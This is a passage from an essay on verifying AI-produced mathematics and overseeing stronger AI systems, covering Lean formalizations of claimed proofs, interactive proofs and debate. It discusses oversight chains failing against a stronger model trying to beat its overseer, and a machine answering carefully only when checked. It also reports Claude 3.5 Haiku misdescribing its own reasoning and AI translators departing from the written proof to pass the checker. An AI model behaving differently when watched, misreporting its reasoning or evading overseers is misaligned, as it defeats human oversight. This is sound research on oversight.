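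Burge defends trusting the result, since the mathematician has neither checked nor understood it. The entitlement to trust it also lapses when there is reason for doubt. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, which is one reason to doubt what machines write about their own reasoning.

Formal proof is a better answer to Tymoczko. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research announced a formal version of the four-colour proof. A small program had checked every step, including the part that Appel and Haken had left to their computer. If Simon supplied proofs of this kind, the Martians could run them through the checker and accept his theorems even if they believed he was a liar. Interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a strong prover, also don't require the prover to be honest.

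In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston interpreted the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof as reflecting a desire to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true, rather than doubt about its correctness. He thought mathematicians' real task was to advance human understanding of mathematics. On this view, the Martians could be right to believe all of Simon's theorems and still be failing as mathematicians.

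### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity and pressure of a fluid change over time. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it could. Some 10,000 AI agents had reached this result in 88 hours. Along with the 166-page paper, OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof, which its GPT-6 Astra model took another 17 hours to produce.

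The company's researchers also helped by giving different versions of the problem to different groups of agents and passing the most useful ideas between groups. They also showed the agents a solution to a related problem about fluids without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents had found that solution in about 50 hours.

Press reports disagreed about whether this was the problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI's proof allows an outside force to act on the fluid, whereas the prize specifies the version without one. But Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the official description of the problem, asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

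| Statement | Space | Outside force | What to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unlimited | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| B | Repeating | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| C | Unlimited | Any smooth force | Some flow breaks down |
| D | Repeating | Any smooth force | Some flow breaks down |

The main theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* matches C. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting in a limited region for a limited time, that takes a fluid from rest to unlimited speed while its kinetic energy stays bounded. D follows from the same construction. The newspaper's mistake is understandable because, as Scientific American explains, most experts leave the force out of the equations and had assumed it would not affect whether a blowup occurs. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), which reworks part of the construction,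 notes that A and B are untouched. Nobody yet knows whether a fluid could blow up without a force.

OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute wouldn't consider the solution until at least two years after publication, and then only if mathematicians had generally accepted it.

The basic idea isn't hard to follow. You can choose any flow that conserves the fluid's volume, put it into the equations and call whatever is left over the outside force. The difficulty is to find a flow that blows up while the leftover force stays smooth. OpenAI's flow is a spinning column of fluid that shrinks towards a point as it speeds up. If τ is the time left before the blowup and h is a fixed number between 0 and 0.01, the column changes roughly like this:

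- radius: τ^(1/2)
- height: τ^(1/2 − h)
- speed: τ^(−1/2 − h)

The column's energy depends on its volume and the square of its speed, so it scales as τ^(1/2 − 3h). If h = 0.005, then by the time τ has fallen to a millionth of its earlier value, the speed has grown by a factor of about 1,070, but the energy has dropped to about 1/810 of its earlier value. The speed can therefore become infinite without infinite energy.

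The force needed to keep the flow going would become infinite in a ring of fluid around the column, so the construction adds ripples. The ripples draw energy from the differences in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid. As they grow, they carry momentum into and out of the ring in a way that cancels the infinite part of the force.

A reader of the paper's opening pages can answer some what-if questions. Without the ripples, the force would become infinite. If the column were perfectly symmetrical above and below its middle, the ripples there wouldn't grow enough, which is why the flow in the paper has a slight upward bias. Such a reader understands something about why the solution works, but is still far from mastering all 166 pages.

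### What mathematicians learned from it

Specialists who tried to read the whole proof were much less happy. In interviews for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans" and didn't yet teach mathematicians much. He complained that readers couldn't tell the important parts from the routine ones, but thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

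Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called the paper terribly written. He isn't a neutral judge, because he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem, and he believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admits. OpenAI denies using their work. Buckmaster was equally critical of one of the three papers he and Alpöge rushed out, writing that it could "only be described as AI slop", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

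Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement that solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding. This is close to Thurston's view. *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (Metz, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao worries about what people lose when a machine does the work, which he compares to having machines lift the weights for you at the gym.

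But few mathematicians thought the result was wrong. Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the Lean code had compiled, meaning Lean had accepted it, and that the community therefore seemed to agree that the proof was correct. It was natural to assume the Lean code was a translation of the paper.

### A wrong proof that became a right one

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show why this assumption is unsafe. They begin with a small theorem: x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. Their deliberately faulty proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that neither factor is negative. You can find the mistake by setting x to 0:

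- original expression: 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1
- faulty factorisation: (−1) × 1² = −1
- correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1): (−1)² × 1 = 1

The theorem is true, because a square is never negative and x + 1 isn't negative in this range. Bastounis and colleagues gave the faulty argument to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead wrote a proof with the correct factorisation. Lean accepted this proof, but that doesn't confirm the original argument.

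In practice, an AI system that translates a proof into Lean keeps revising its attempt until the checker accepts it. The checker tests whether the attempt proves the theorem, not whether it follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar departures in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma limits how much rougher a function can become under an operation that undoes differentiation in a particular direction. In the paper, controlling a given number of the result's derivatives requires controlling four more derivatives of the original function. The closest Lean theorem requires five more.

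To see where the four comes from, break the function into waves and let r stand for a wave's frequency:

1. With four extra derivatives under control, the size of each wave falls off at least as fast as 1/r⁴.
2. Undoing the differentiation can cost a factor of r, which leaves 1/r³.
3. The waves live on a two-dimensional surface, so the number with frequency near r grows in proportion to r. Together they contribute about 1/r².

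The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, so four extra derivatives are enough. With three, this argument would give 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The Lean proof uses five, which makes the terms shrink faster than necessary.

This difference is probably harmless, because the functions in the lemma have derivatives of every order, including the fifth, and the Lean proof as a whole compiles. But Lean hasn't confirmed the lemma as the paper states it, so anyone who wants to be sure of that version has to check an argument like the one above.

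The second mismatch is in a more important part of the proof. To establish statement C, the paper must show that one flow blows up and that no other flow obeys the same equations under the same force and stays smooth. It does the second by proving that any two such flows must be the same. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean version of one step in this uniqueness proof reaches a different estimate by a different method. The paper cites a theorem from the literature for that step, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact. That may be because a formal proof can't rely on a citation, and the simpler fact was easier to prove from scratch.

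Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the written proof that people are trying to learn from is not the one Lean checked, which hardly anyone will read.

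Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, and that the task is harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop. But a translator that fails on some contrived texts could still handle every paper that mathematicians care about, so the mismatches are better evidence of a practical problem.

### What somebody still has to read

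Lean guarantees only the formal statement, and only if the proof compiles without added axioms or the keyword "sorry", which marks a missing step. Somebody still has to read that statement, and every definition it depends on, to find out what the proof establishes.

Small details in a translation can completely change what a statement means. In another of Bastounis and colleagues' examples, a textbook defines n as the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that isn't the sum of two such numbers. No such n exists, because every number is the sum of itself and 0. The textbook then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Lean's standard command for the smallest number in a set gives 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this command makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and it compiles even though the textbook's n doesn't exist.

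Errors like this have occurred on a large scale. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta claimed that 56% of the target statements in one book were done, but Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked through them and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Meta had mostly used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. People caught the errors by reading the statements, which is far easier than reading proofs but still requires knowledge of the subject.

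For Navier–Stokes, a reader has to confirm that terms such as "smooth" and "kinetic energy" mean the same in Lean as in the prize description. The theorem is about the equations, which treat a fluid as continuous. Real water consists of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so a proof that passes Lean's check is no evidence that water could blow up.

### Five physicists and a proof they didn't fully understand

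A later case showed the difference between checking and understanding even more clearly. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical framework physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving its prize problem requires proving that the theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically sound, and that it has a mass gap, which would rule out massless particles. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had proved existence. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit reported in his blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that OpenAI at first gave the 1,147-page written proof to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross instead of publishing it.

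The committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Its members had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They published this code but withheld the written proof, which they said "we do not claim to fully understand". They sensibly relied on Lean to check the reasoning and on their own expertise to check the meaning of the statement.

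The committee has since also released the written proof, after criticism of the secrecy. Woit reports in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments mostly compare the Lean statements with the written claims, and that its assessments of two related results are highly incomplete.

Woit makes a more serious objection in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. The official problem description excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the proof also establishes what the resulting theory is like, and Woit says OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind. A compactness argument shows that some sequence of approximations converges to a limit, without identifying the limit. For example, any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sequence that closes in on some value, but this doesn't tell you the value.

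Woit is a harsh critic of the whole project, but the document he quotes is public. If he is right, the theorem is not the one the prize asks for, even if Lean checked every line correctly. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the problem description, called the result a "very important milestone", so it may matter a great deal even if it falls short of the prize. People have to settle this kind of disagreement by reading the statement and arguing about what the problem meant, because running the checker again can't.

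### Whether the ideas or the writing cause the difficulty

The evidence suggests that mathematicians struggle to follow these proofs mainly because of the writing and the length. Gómez-Serrano's complaints are ones a referee might make about any badly organised paper, and he expects rewriting to help. If mathematicians couldn't follow the proofs because the ideas were beyond them, this would be the first good example for premise 4.

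The ideas also build on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine traces the Navier–Stokes work to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid, who built blowups by combining an infinite series of well-behaved flows. Their method didn't keep the force smooth, and doing so was the remaining step. The Yang–Mills proof extends a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s, which suggests that people lacked the time and patience for this proof rather than the ability to think of it.

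Researchers have also begun to study parts of the Navier–Stokes proof separately. Within weeks, *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) studied all solutions that share two properties of OpenAI's flow. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) deals with the shrinking column, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), which followed in November, deals with the ripples. Dividing the argument this way could answer some of Gómez-Serrano's complaints, but a new version isn't necessarily clearer, and it isn't yet known whether other mathematicians will learn more from it.

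Bad exposition can do lasting damage even when the author is human. Thurston recalled that early in his career he proved a string of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but wrote them up so that only people who shared his background could follow. Other mathematicians soon left the field, partly because they thought he would solve its remaining problems. He later put much more effort into explaining his ideas, which he thought did more for mathematics than proving further theorems would have.

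An AI system could produce proofs much faster than Thurston did. On the day it announced the Yang–Mills result, OpenAI also announced solutions to two other long-standing problems, one in geometry and one about the speed of algorithms. If results keep arriving at this rate, most may never get a human explanation, even if each could have had one.

Rewriting a computer proof will not always make it understandable. Fifty years after Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem, it has a shorter proof and a formal one, but nobody has found one that a person could check without a computer. Mathematicians understand the proof's strategy and why each arrangement on its list matters, but their best answer to why the theorem is true is still that a computer checked every case on the list and each one worked.

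## How a weaker party can check a stronger one, and where it must rely on trust

A proof checker can't verify most of what people would want from a superintelligence, because nobody has put questions like whether a drug is safe or whether a government's plan will work into a formal language. But checking doesn't always require a formal proof. Computer scientists have worked out several ways for someone with little computing power to test the claims of someone with far more.

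### Answers that are hard to find but easy to check

If you look for the factors of 8051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn, you will fail 22 times before you reach 83. If somebody tells you the factors are 83 and 97, you can confirm it with one multiplication. For a 600-digit number, trying the primes one by one could take longer than the age of the universe, but a laptop can still do the multiplication in an instant.

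NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without such evidence. Every question in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same.

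A problem in NP is guaranteed to have quickly checkable evidence only when the answer is yes. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates this with a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long, and anyone with the map data could check its length by adding up the distances. To show that no route was shorter, researchers had to rule out all the others, which took another fourteen months and the equivalent of 85 years of work by one computer. The driver with the navigation app had the same problem when she wanted to confirm that her route was the quickest.

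By June 2003, long before they finished, the researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units. Helsgaun's tour was therefore at most 69 units too long, which is less than 0.01 percent. Eurasia Review recommends that planning systems report a limit of this kind with each plan. A superintelligence could do the same for some of its solutions, and people could then decide whether the remaining doubt mattered.

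### What became of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how much harder it is to find a solution than to check one. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which you can picture as a panel of switches and a list of conditions. Each condition names up to three switches and requires at least one of them to be in a stated position. You can check a setting of the switches by reading down the list. The hypothesis is that any method for deciding whether a suitable setting exists needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of switches and c is a fixed number above zero.

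Many results about what computers can't do quickly assume this hypothesis, and it is probably false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that would refute it. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the running time is

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

where the O hides a constant. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. But it grows only slightly more slowly. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are natural ones, then for a million switches the exponent drops from 1,000,000 to about 706,000. Finding a setting would still be hopeless, and checking one would still be easy.

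Experts differ in how firmly they say the hypothesis has been refuted. Lance Fortnow wrote two days later, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that he hadn't verified the proof but it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". Brunner and colleagues treat it as refuted. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), from November, still calls the algorithms "reported" and makes one of its results conditional on OpenAI's theorem.

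An argument about the limits of a superintelligence should therefore not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the results built on it still hold in a slightly weaker form if an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, is true. The older conjecture allows small savings like the new one but rules out any method that reduces the exponent from n to a fixed lower power of n, such as n^0.99. Fortnow adds that the new algorithm gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, and whether P equals NP is still an open question. The checking methods described below don't assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

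### Questioning a machine that knows more

A checker can sometimes test a claim by asking unpredictable questions, even when there is no known short evidence for it. Theorists call this an interactive proof. The standard example, from Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson in the 1980s, is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some pairs. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other.

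One successful renaming shows that two graphs are isomorphic. To show that they aren't, it seems that you would have to rule out every renaming, and for 30 points there are about 2.7 × 10³² of them. Suppose a machine claims that graphs A and B are not isomorphic. In each round:

1. The checker tosses a coin where the machine can't see it. She takes graph A for heads and graph B for tails.
2. She renames the points at random and sends the machine the result.
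3. The machine says whether it came from A or B.
4. She compares the answer with her coin and rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

If the graphs are different, a powerful enough machine will always get the answer right. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of one looks just like a shuffled copy of the other, so the machine can only guess, however intelligent it is. A false claim therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round and a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing 20.

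The checker ends up almost certain that the claim is true but doesn't learn why, because the machine only reports how her own coin landed. If someone moved one line in graph A, she would have to start again to find out whether the claim still held. The test works even if the machine is dishonest, as long as she keeps her coin flips secret. A machine that could predict her random choices would pass every round even if its claim were false.

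In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Fortnow and others, proved that interactive proofs work for exactly those questions that a computer could answer with memory limited to a fixed power of the question's length, however long it took. This theorem is known as IP = PSPACE. These questions include which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A checker could be convinced that White has a winning strategy without seeing the strategy.

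The main technique turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. This equals 1 for three of the four settings of x and y, so the total over all four is 3. A checker can confirm the total without going through the settings:

1. She asks the machine to add up the cases y = 0 and y = 1 and leave x as a letter. The right reply is x + 1. She puts in 0 and 1 for x and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
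2. She picks a number for x at random, say 5, which makes the reply equal 6. She asks for the expression with x = 5 and y left as a letter. The right reply is 5 − 4y, and putting in 0 and 1 gives 5 + 1 = 6.
3. She picks a random y, say 7, which gives −23. She then works out the original formula herself: 5 + 7 − 35 = −23.

Suppose the machine had claimed a total of 4. Its first reply would have to be wrong, perhaps 2x + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random x will almost certainly expose a difference. At x = 5 the false reply gives 11 instead of 6, and the machine then has to defend the 11. Unless it is very lucky, the false numbers continue until the last step, where the checker calculates the true value herself. With a thousand variables there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings but only a thousand rounds. (Real versions use remainders after division by a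 large prime, to keep the numbers manageable.)

This is one of the strongest theoretical reasons to think we can verify some things we don't understand. But it applies only to questions with an exact meaning, and nobody knows how to turn "this drug is safe for pregnant women" into a sum. The machine must also be able to work out the answers.

### Setting two machines against each other

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method for less exact questions. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards whichever one the judge prefers. They hoped it would be harder to lie than to refute a lie.

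The judge of a debate doesn't have to follow the whole argument. If one debater says that a long calculation is right and the other disagrees, the second has to say which part is wrong, and they then argue about that part. If each exchange narrows the dispute to a tenth of what was left, six exchanges reduce a million steps to one, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues showed that in an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge who could check only NP questions without help could settle any question in PSPACE by judging a debate.

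"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small test with pictures of handwritten digits. A judge program that was given six randomly chosen pixels of a digit named it correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

Debate depends on the honest side being able to find the flaw. In 2020, after trials with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Christiano described what happens when it can't. For example, a 600-digit number might be the product of two large primes. A quick test shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims each range contains none. The honest debater knows at least one of the thousand claims is false but can't say which, and the dishonest debater may not know either. The judge sees a long argument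 in which nobody has pointed out a mistake.

In this example, the honest debater could show the judge the quick test instead. For a question about a new material or an economic policy, there may be no quick test.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low. In the example, the estimator could give each range a 99.9% chance of being free of factors. To challenge one of these estimates, the prover would have to know something about that particular range, which it doesn't.

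If the thousand claims were independent and each had a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win this kind of debate with about as much computing effort as its opponent. The proof assumes that honest arguments are stable, meaning that slight changes in the probabilities of the steps don't greatly change the conclusion. This is a substantial restriction, because a single false step invalidates a thousand-step mathematical proof, making it as fragile as the argument about ranges. Good evidence in medicine or engineering is often sturdier because it has several lines of support that don't all have to hold.

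### Experiments with weak judges

Early results with people were mixed. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short written debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text they had little time to read. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate at greater length about stories the judges couldn't see. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

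Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a model that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, using quotations that the judge could rely on. Human judges who hadn't read the story were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Judges that were weaker language models were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, which is encouraging because it could have helped the debater defending the wrong answer more.

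But these judges could have understood the story if someone had given it to them. Someone judging a superintelligence might have every relevant document and still be unable to follow. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) came closer to that situation by using weak language models to judge stronger ones on several kinds of task. The judges were more accurate with debate than with a single expert on every kind of task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when only the debaters had the text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

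In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how oversight changes as the difference in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play games in which a weaker player tried to supervise or catch a stronger one. They then fitted curves to the results using Elo ratings, where a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten points out of eleven.

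They then calculated the best that a chain of overseers could do. In such a chain, a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer, the estimated chances of success were:

| Task | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate weakness in computer code | 10.0% |
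| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success rates drop further with stronger systems. Adding more steps makes each one smaller, but every step has to succeed. If ten steps each have an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60%.

These figures come from simple games, and the curves may not apply to much more capable models or to human overseers with good tools. The stronger player in these games is also assumed to be trying to beat its overseer, which a well-trained system might never do. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that oversight will keep up without further work.

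In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) reports that nine mathematicians confirmed the argument and rewrote it for human readers in a companion paper published the same day.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis took people a little longer. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that were simpler but gave a slower algorithm. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes an 18-page, self-contained proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a month after the announcements. Mazor and Pass say the main ideas behind its constructions are their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore approaches. These later proofs gave people another way to check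 the conclusion and a better chance of understanding it, but they did not confirm the companies' proofs line by line.

In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said he would still have preferred a human to make the discovery and explain the thinking behind it, which is often worth more than the solution. He also said that verifying and explaining used to be the less glamorous half of a researcher's job and might soon be the only part left, and only "until next year".

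### Where checking comes too late or can't settle the matter

Mathematics is well suited to checking because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what happens after it is written. Many of the solutions people hope to get from a superintelligence would succeed or fail depending on later events.

Some claims are about the distant future. Suppose a machine designs a store for nuclear waste and predicts that the store will stay sealed for 10,000 years. Engineers can test the metal, run the design through their own models and compare the predicted corrosion over the next decade with what they measure. These checks are useful, but a design can pass all of them and still fail because of a process that only starts after 500 years, when everyone who relied on the machine's prediction will be dead.

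Other plans cause harm that appears only when it is too late to prevent. From the 1940s doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone, DES, to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues linked it to a rare cancer in women in their teens and early twenties whose mothers had taken it. Examining the mothers during pregnancy would not have revealed this. But researchers could test whether DES prevented miscarriages, and a trial in 1953 found that it didn't. Doctors kept prescribing it. People can often check part of a claim in time, but the check helps only if they act on the result.

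Checking that a plan has no harmful side effects is also much harder than checking that it achieves its aim. One harmful effect would disprove the claim that there are none, just as one shorter tour would have shown that Helsgaun's wasn't the best. But to confirm the claim, someone has to rule out every way the plan could cause harm. This is why Vinge's slow-thinking masters could read every word of their prisoner's advice and still miss what it would lead to.

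Disagreements about values pose a different problem, which more time wouldn't solve. Suppose a machine recommends that a health service spend less on hip operations for old people and more on vaccines for children. Statisticians can check how many infections the vaccines would prevent and how many people would go on walking in pain, but they can't determine by measurement how to weigh one against the other. In a debate, two careful judges could agree on every fact and still vote for different sides. The machine can help by separating its factual claims from its judgements about what matters, so that people can check the first and argue among themselves about the second. If it mixes them, a judge may accept a value judgement because the facts presented with it were correct.

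### Relying on experts, human and artificial

When people can neither check nor understand a result, they have to trust it or do without it. They trust such results constantly. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig describes a physics paper by 99 authors on the lifetime of charmed particles. None of them could have done the experiment alone, so each had to rely on colleagues for parts of it. He concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the group rather than to any member.

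According to Hardwig's *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), people who rely on an expert without being able to check her work have to assume that she is truthful, competent and careful, and that she knows the limits of her own knowledge. With a colleague, they have some evidence of these qualities from her training, her reputation and what she would lose by cheating. With a new machine, they would have to find other evidence.

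*Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (Alvin Goldman, 2001) describes five sources of such evidence for a beginner. You can listen to how rival experts answer one another, which debate is meant to organise. You can also ask whether other experts agree with an expert, and look at that expert's qualifications, interest in the answer and track record.

Goldman warned that agreement among experts is weak evidence if they aren't independent. A guru's disciples will all agree with the guru, so a thousand of them provide hardly more evidence than one. The same concern applies when AI models check each other's work. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic's paper on the Exponential Time Hypothesis states that AI models wrote its Lean proof and that "other instances of the same models" reviewed it. AI models also compared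 the Lean proof with the printed one, which a proof checker can't do. Two independent reviewers who each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred, but two copies with the same blind spot may still miss one in ten.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in about 17 million lines of Lean. No person could read them, so checking them depends on software. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the core of Lean's checker several times in different programming languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising a human review of the work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They have asked OpenAI for all its raw data and said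 that people shouldn't take their involvement as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek, whose test counts a computation as opaque if people can't check its steps by hand, don't think opacity makes it unreasonable to believe the result. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018) they defend computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing what a computer simulation indicates if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. She doesn't need to follow the computation, but there must be good grounds for calling it reliable. They name four:

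- Programmers have verified that the code solves its equations correctly, and scientists have validated the results against measurements.
- The results stay much the same when someone varies the assumptions or uses another model.
- The method has a history of successes and failures.
- Experts have used their knowledge to build the simulation and judge its output.

This explains well why people believe a weather forecast. On this view, Mr Truetemp's month of comparing his thoughts with a thermometer also justifies his trust in them. Durán has since applied the idea to AI in medicine, where it is more controversial.

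Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pointed out in 1998 that every process belongs to many types, which can differ in reliability. For example, one could describe the process behind a scan diagnosis as "a neural network", "a network that is right 95% of the time on chest scans" or "a network reading a scan from an unfamiliar machine". Reliabilism has no rule for choosing among these descriptions, and the choice determines whether the patient should believe the diagnosis.

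Richard Levenson and colleagues (2015) trained pigeons to tell cancerous breast tissue from healthy tissue in microscope images, and the birds did well on new images. The birds also learned to give the right answers for a training set of X-rays showing suspicious lumps, but they failed on new X-rays because they had only memorised the old ones. No one could have told the difference from the training scores alone. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado uses the pigeons to argue that accuracy isn't enough to justify replacing radiologists.

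Three of the four grounds would also be weaker for a superintelligence than for a climate model. A trained network has no equations it is supposed to solve, so there is less to verify. Experts may not be able to judge its output, and other models that agree with it may share its mistakes. Trust would have to depend mostly on its history of success and failure.

### What a track record proves

Suppose people check 300 of a machine's answers and find no errors. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 1%:

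0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If an AI gets at least 1% of its answers wrong, a check of 300 answers would find no errors less than 5% of the time. A perfect score on 300 answers therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a perfect score is 3 divided by the number of answers checked. Getting that limit below one in a million would take about three million answers with no errors.

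A limit of 1% may be too high. A machine with an error rate of 0.5% would get through 300 checks without a mistake 22% of the time, and would then make about 50 errors in the next 10,000 answers. If the checkers notice only half of the errors, the limit rises to about 2%.

The calculation works only if the 300 answers are a random sample of the ones people mean to rely on. A machine might answer carefully only when a check seems likely. Checkers can prevent this by getting all the answers first and then drawing the sample at random. But they can't sample answers that nobody can check, which are the ones for which they most need a track record. Three hundred correct answers about known drugs are little evidence that the machine is right about a drug that works in an entirely new way, just as the pigeons' success with tissue samples was little evidence of how they would do with X-rays.

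Goldman's example of eclipses suggests a partial way around this. Someone who can't do the astronomy can still see whether the sky goes dark at the predicted minute. Likewise, people could ask a superintelligence questions whose answers they can't check now but will be able to check in a year, and record what it says. A good record on these questions would be better evidence than a good record on questions that people could already answer. This method wouldn't work for questions about the next 10,000 years, or for plans that people can carry out only once.

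### Who will be able to check

The reliability of a track record depends on the people who keep it. Park argues that the United States is losing such people by cutting research budgets and doctoral places in mathematics while machines take over producing proofs. In his view, "a proof is a product", while understanding is a capacity that takes years of training and that a country can't rebuild on demand. He writes that even if every surgical procedure were on video, nobody would attempt open-heart surgery on that basis.

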